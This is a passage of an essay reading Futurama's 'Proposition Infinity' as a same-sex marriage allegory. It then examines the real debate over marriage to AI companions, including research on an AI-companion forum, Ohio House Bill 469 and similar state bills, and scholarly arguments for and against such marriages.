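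The best evidence that the episode is about gay marriage, rather than marriage to machines, is that nobody in it questions whether Bender has a mind. That is the first objection people would raise to marrying a robot, and writers interested in the subject would hardly have left it out. They left it out because nobody makes a similar objection to gay marriage.

The same silence can support a different reading, though. When the opponents of Proposition Infinity admit in their advertisement that they couldn't think of any horrible consequences, the joke depends on there being no obvious reason to object. There would be one if Bender were a talking toaster, so viewers have to assume that he can love someone and make a promise. His opponents make a similar assumption. Preacherbot's scripture forbids robots to lie down with humans, rather than the other way round, and only someone responsible for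 their actions can sin. On this reading, the episode makes robot persons seem ordinary without arguing that they could exist.

Cohen gives some support to seeing the show's robots as persons. "We want people to think of our characters as real people," he said in Discover's *David X. Cohen on the New Season of Futurama (New Episode Spoilers!)*, "even if they're not technically people." In Lightspeed's *David X. Cohen*, he calls Bender the most human character on the show and credits the Polish writer Stanisław Lem with the idea that robots could be characters. He recalls a Lem story about a planet of murderous robots who all turn out to be humans in disguise. *Futurama* did a similar episode in which the robots are real.

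Cohen made the first of these remarks to explain why the show avoids cartoon physics, not to make a claim about machines. I would not put much weight on it if it didn't fit what viewers see.

 

That remark concerns every character in the show, including the aliens, and viewers can accept a character as a person during an episode without believing anything about real robots. They don't always accept Bender as a person, either, and could care about his love life while finding his attempts to die harmless. Cohen told Lightspeed that the show's suicide booths caused little outrage, especially since the character who wanted to use them was a machine.

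The two readings are compatible. The writers meant the robots as stand-ins, and the stand-ins work because Bender already seems like a person. It follows only that if a robot were like Bender, its being a robot would be a poor reason to forbid it to marry. Ryan Jenkins, in another essay that Bishop quotes, says the show's robots "appear to make decisions" and to remember the past. With a real machine, the difficulty would be knowing whether the appearance was accurate. The writers can decide that Bender feels things, but a real intelligent robot might feel nothing and so lack sentience, which the Prindle Institute says ethicists use to mean the ability to feel pain and pleasure.

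### Consent and reprogramming

The allegory fits worst where somebody can edit a robot's desires. Judge Walker found no credible evidence that therapy can change a person's sexual orientation, and opponents of conversion camps often rely on that finding. Camp Rectifier apparently failed on Fatbot, but the upgrade machine in "Obsoletely Fabulous" reversed Roberto's feelings in seconds, so a camp with that machine might work. Someone who objects to sending Bender there would then have to argue that there was nothing wrong with him and that nobody should rewrite him against his will. Those arguments also apply to gay people, and they would still hold if conversion therapy worked.

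A robot's original desires raise a similar problem. If the Professor designed the operating system of all Mom's robots, then he may have written the software that lets them fall for humans, even though he is the leading opponent of robosexual marriage. This alone doesn't make Bender's love for Amy fake. Humans don't choose what attracts them either, and a desire can be someone's own whatever its source. The source matters more when the person who writes the desire profits from it, or when the desire is for one particular customer.

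The Lucy Liu robot is programmed to like Fry, and nothing suggests that it could have turned him down. It shows courage when it defends the group, so it may have a will of its own in other matters. Bender, by contrast, insults Amy, proposes to her and then walks out. He behaves badly, but his leaving is good evidence that his earlier "yes" was a real choice.

Giving the Liu robot a richer mind would not solve this. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from humans would deserve similar consideration, and that its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their child. If the Liu robot were such a being, building it to adore a buyer would seriously wrong it, and marrying it would not undo that. The paper also recommends against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear.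 Kidnappster sold that kind of product, and when Fry blanked the robot, he could not tell whether he was erasing a recording or killing someone.

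## Marriage to an AI in law and argument since 2010

### "Robosexual" in later use

In December 2016, news sites reported that Lilly, a French woman, was engaged to a robot she had built from a French company's open-source technology. According to Complex's *Woman wants to marry robot she built* (2016), the couple had lived together for a year and were waiting for France to legalize marriage between humans and robots. China Daily (2017) quoted her Twitter profile: "I'm a proud robosexual, we don't hurt anybody, we are just happy." She was proud to use a word that Bender was afraid people would apply to him. She may have got it from *Futurama*, but the coverage doesn't make the connection.

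The 2021 column in The Federalist used "I Dated a Robot" to argue against sex robots. It also raised an objection that the episode's mock film never makes, and a better one than the film's warning about the end of civilization. Some designers have their robots give consent before sex, but the columnist argues that a machine designed to say yes hasn't agreed to anything. Kate Devlin, who defended sex robots in the debate that prompted the column, accepted this about present machines, saying, "This is not a sentient creature."

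Scholars of robot rights often cite fiction. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial beings and found Isaac Asimov in 71, *Frankenstein* in 30 and *Star Trek* in 23. *Futurama* is not on the list, but Harris chose the search terms in advance and may not have searched for it. There is also no sign that the show influenced the legislators who later wrote bills against marriage to an AI. In interviews, they talk about liability, religion and news stories about chatbots.

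### People who call an AI their spouse

By 2025, some people were calling chatbots their husbands and wives. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. The researchers collected 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had a language model classify each one. About 37% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with less than 3% each for the companion services Replika and Character.AI. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had begun by accident, often while the writer was working on something else, and in 6.5% the writer had set out to find one.

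Several of the posts concern engagements and weddings. One user's companion, Kasper, proposed after five months and chose the ring from photographs the user had sent. Another user wears rings for two companions and held "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding". A third proposed on one knee, but the companion refused, saying that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work. The user kept courting her until "she relented". Because the refusal gave way when the user persisted, it is weak evidence that the companion has a will of its own.

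The researchers don't say how many members consider themselves married. Their other numbers are also uncertain, because they studied top-ranked posts, which are the ones members liked most, and because the language model that classified the posts agreed only moderately with a second model. A quarter of the posts reported a clear net benefit and 3% a net harm, but people who had a bad experience may not post in a forum for enthusiasts.

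The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient because it "tends to derail what the community is about". The "Proposition Infinity" writers also left out this question, but for the sake of the allegory.

Such forums are also only partly about romance. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favored posts about attachment.

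A small wedding trade has appeared, although these ceremonies have no legal effect in the United States. In a Wired report, *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, Parham (2026) describes a website that sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15 and a wedding planner who started her business after her own AI companion proposed. An officiant at a themed chapel in Las Vegas took a call from a Californian who wanted to marry her chatbot, but that wedding had not yet taken place.

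### Ohio House Bill 469

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, introduced *H. B. No. 469* on September 23, 2025 to keep marriage to an AI from being legally recognized. The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produces its outputs by computation. Bender would meet this definition. According to Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University who testified on the bill, spellcheck would too.

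The first operative section declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It also denies them every form of legal personhood and says that nobody may consider them conscious or self-aware. The next provision bars an AI system from being the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI, and any attempt to marry one "is void and has no legal effect".

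The bill sets no penalty for holding a ceremony, so couples like those on Reddit could still hold them and wear rings. They would lose no legal rights, because they have none as couples now. The clause also rules out marriage between two machines, which Proposition Infinity did not cover.

Later sections bar AI systems from owning property or running companies, and make the owner or user responsible for harm a system causes. Under the bill, Bender could not have inherited his uncle's castle, and the people he robs would have to sue his owner. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for Ohio's legislators, also notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

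Stephen Colbert, who had parodied "Gathering Storm" in 2009, made fun of the marriage ban on television. Claggett took the jokes well. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that the ban was an "amusing" part of a bill mainly about who is legally responsible when a machine does harm. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI* quotes him as saying that the bill isn't about "Optimus walking down the aisle", a reference to Tesla's humanoid robot. But he also gives a religious reason, that humans bear the image of God and machines don't, however well they talk. He says a donkey that could speak would still not be a human.

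Supporters of the bill also want the marriage ban to keep software from making medical and financial decisions for a partner who is too ill to make them, as a spouse often can. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backed the bill mainly for its rules on liability. TechNet, a trade association whose members include leading AI companies, opposed it because of those rules, which it called "an existential risk" for developers.

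The Ohio House of Representatives' committee record for *House Bill 469* lists three hearings in October and November 2025 and no vote. The bill was still pending in August 2026 while Claggett revised it. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported on November 9 that the legislature was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. If the bill does not pass by the end of the two-year session, Claggett will have to reintroduce it.

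The Ohio bill takes the issues in the opposite order from the episode. In New New York, robots already own property and stand trial, and only their right to marry humans is still in dispute. Claggett's bill first denies that a machine can be a person, and the marriage ban follows almost automatically from that.

### The other states

By Parham's count, legislators introduced 23 bills on the legal rights of AI systems between 2022 and August 2026. Few deal with marriage.

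| State | Measure | Outcome | Declares AI nonsentient | Bars marriage to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Enacted | No | Not by name |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Enacted | No | Not by name |
| Utah | 2024 law | Enacted | No | Not by name |
| Tennessee | 2026 law | Enacted | No | Not by name |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 (2026) | Passed the House, died in the Senate | No | Not by name |
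| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act (2026) | Passed the Senate, died in a House committee | Yes | Yes |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 (2025) | No committee vote recorded | Yes | Yes |

All four enacted laws explicitly deny personhood to AI. They obstruct marriage to an AI only indirectly, because a spouse has to be a person. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah list AI with things such as animals and inanimate objects, while Tennessee's law is specifically about AI and other machines.

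Some of these measures have little to do with AI. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights in November 2024, a state representative responded with a bill against personhood for nonhuman things, including AI and the weather. Tony Rost, who runs the organization The Harder Problem, describes this in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. He treats the measures in nine states as laws about AI consciousness, a description that fits only the Ohio and Missouri bills well.

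Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) records that the bill cleared committee in the Senate and died on May 14. Its summary doesn't mention marriage, but SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying, "We're starting to see stories of people trying to marry AI companions." Maynard thought AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on it.

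The marriage clause in the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1746* matches Ohio's almost word for word. A Senate bill with the same title, from the Republican Joe Nicola, got further, passing the Senate before a House committee unanimously rejected it in May 2026. Business groups had argued that it would stifle innovation. Nicola plans to file a similar bill for the session beginning in January 2027.

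Nicola, who is also a pastor, defends the ban with a slippery-slope argument. If people can marry a machine, he asked Parham, "what keeps them from marrying their animal or a tree"? The episode mocks the same warning with Bender's ghost and horse. The usual reply is that marriage requires consent, which rules out animals, trees and probably today's chatbots, but would not rule out a machine that could consent.

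### Can a law declare that AI is not sentient?

Critics of the Ohio bill often accept its marriage ban but object to the clause about sentience. The human rights lawyer Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon agree with Claggett that nobody should be able to marry ChatGPT, and they doubt that today's AI is conscious. But they point out in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025) that the law already forbids marriage to animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. Whether animals have feelings is a question of fact, and the ban doesn't depend on the answer. Alexander and Simon would prefer a narrow ban on legal marriage to text-based language models, with periodic review.

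They also worry that someone with an AI-driven limb or brain implant might count as partly AI and lose the right to marry. A court is unlikely to read the bill that way, because the wearer would still be a "natural person" under its definitions.

Rost objects to the bills' permanence. In a survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost doesn't think this calls for precautions now, but would have the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanent" is a little strong, since any later legislature could repeal these laws, but obsolete laws can stay on the books for a long time, as Proposition 8 did.

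A defender could reply that the clause only tells courts how to treat AI, much as the law treats a company as a person without believing it has a mind. But then the clause adds very little, because other parts of the bill already deny AI personhood and assign liability. Claggett also doesn't seem to mean it that way, since he told Evans that he was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient".

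Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested to Parham that legislators consider one right at a time. Whether an AI should be able to sign a contract depends on whom that would help or hurt, and the answer may be different for marriage. This seems right. Companies can sign contracts but can't marry, so a state can prevent marriage to an AI without settling every other question about AI first.

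### Would a ban last?

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the same two critics, Alexander and Simon, and the jurist Frédéric Pinard also examine what would happen if a state allowed such marriages. They start from the distinction between subjects of the law, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. AI systems are currently objects, and an object can't consent to a marriage. A state could make an exception for companion robots, but other areas of law would then stop making sense. For instance, a robot spouse would have no rights regarding the couple's adopted child and might not be able to sign the child up for a school activity.

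Courts in several countries treat the choice of a spouse as a fundamental right, which could also make a total ban hard to defend. Alexander and colleagues therefore think a ban may not survive if a significant share of people want to marry robots and the robots show abilities that matter to marriage, such as a capacity for love and an understanding of what the ceremony commits them to. They add that opponents might struggle to name a public purpose for the ban beyond religious conviction, as the opponents in the "No on Infinity" advertisement did.

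The first condition is far from being met. Alexander and Simon cite a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 19% of about 1,000 American high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romance with an AI. A whole class could have answered yes because of one such student. The Institute for Family Studies reports that a quarter of young adults believe AI may replace human romance, but people can expect that without wanting it, and neither figure measures support for legal marriage.

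Demand alone would not be enough. Adults may not marry their siblings however much they want to, and *Obergefell* concerned a union of two persons. The second condition therefore matters more. If an AI companion could understand and accept the duties of a spouse, anyone who claimed that only a human can be a spouse would need to defend that claim.

### Cheong's case against marriage to a superintelligence

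In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), Inyoung Cheong offers a secular defense that doesn't assume machines are stupid or unfeeling. Cheong imagines a companion far more capable and reliable than any today and leaves open whether it is sentient. Brad, a lonely novelist in Maine, is in his forties when he buys a companion called Amer. He lives with her for decades and adopts his orphaned nephew, whom Amer helps to raise. As Brad's health fails, he wants Amer to make his medical decisions, look after the boy and keep their private conversations out of court.

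Gay couples had similar needs before they could marry. After Sharon Kowalski suffered brain injuries in a car accident in 1983, her parents became her guardians and shut her partner, Karen Thompson, out of decisions about her care. Thompson fought for nearly eight years before a Minnesota court made her guardian. Cheong concedes that Brad's wishes are reasonable but thinks powers of attorney, trusts and better privacy law could meet many of them without a marriage. Opponents of same-sex marriage also used to recommend private contracts to gay couples, so Cheong's argument works only if there is a good reason to treat Brad and Amer differently from those couples.

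Cheong gives three differences between Amer and a human spouse. Marriage joins two families, who then help each other through illness and money trouble, but Amer has no family. A human spouse can leave, which makes the decision to stay meaningful, whereas Amer stays for as long as Brad pays. A company can also read what Brad tells Amer, change her personality or shut her down.

The argument from kinship seems the weakest. It resembles the claim by Proposition 8's sponsors that marriage exists for procreation, and it has a similar problem, because states let infertile couples marry and also let people with no living relatives marry. Cheong answers that even two people without relatives have friends and neighbors who can see how they treat each other. But states also let two recluses marry, and clerks don't check whether anyone will visit them.

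Amer's inability to leave is a more serious objection, because it bears on consent. But the company built Amer that way, so the objection would not apply to a companion that could leave.

Corporate control is the strongest of the three, and there is already evidence for it. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had been "happily married for 10 months" when a ChatGPT update changed her companion, and it then rejected her. In-laws can interfere in a human marriage, but no third party can change a spouse's character overnight. A companion that ran on its owner's computer would avoid some of this control, as Cheong acknowledges, though its developers would still have shaped its character.

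These differences explain why Cheong uses the court cases on same-sex marriage only as a guide to how judges reason about new claims. The law had unjustly excluded gay couples from marriage. Both partners were human beings who could take on obligations, surprise each other and connect their families. Cheong thinks an AI companion can't do these things, so someone can support same-sex marriage and oppose marriage to an AI without contradiction.

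Cheong wants legislatures to bar AI systems from marrying, as the Ohio bill does, but opposes a blanket denial of personhood. The law has given companies and rivers specific rights where those rights served a purpose, and Cheong thinks it could do the same for AI.

Bender would do better than Amer on Cheong's tests because he has relatives and can leave. But Mom's company built him, and opponents of Proposition Infinity could have asked Amy what she would do if the company used its upgrade machine on him after they married.
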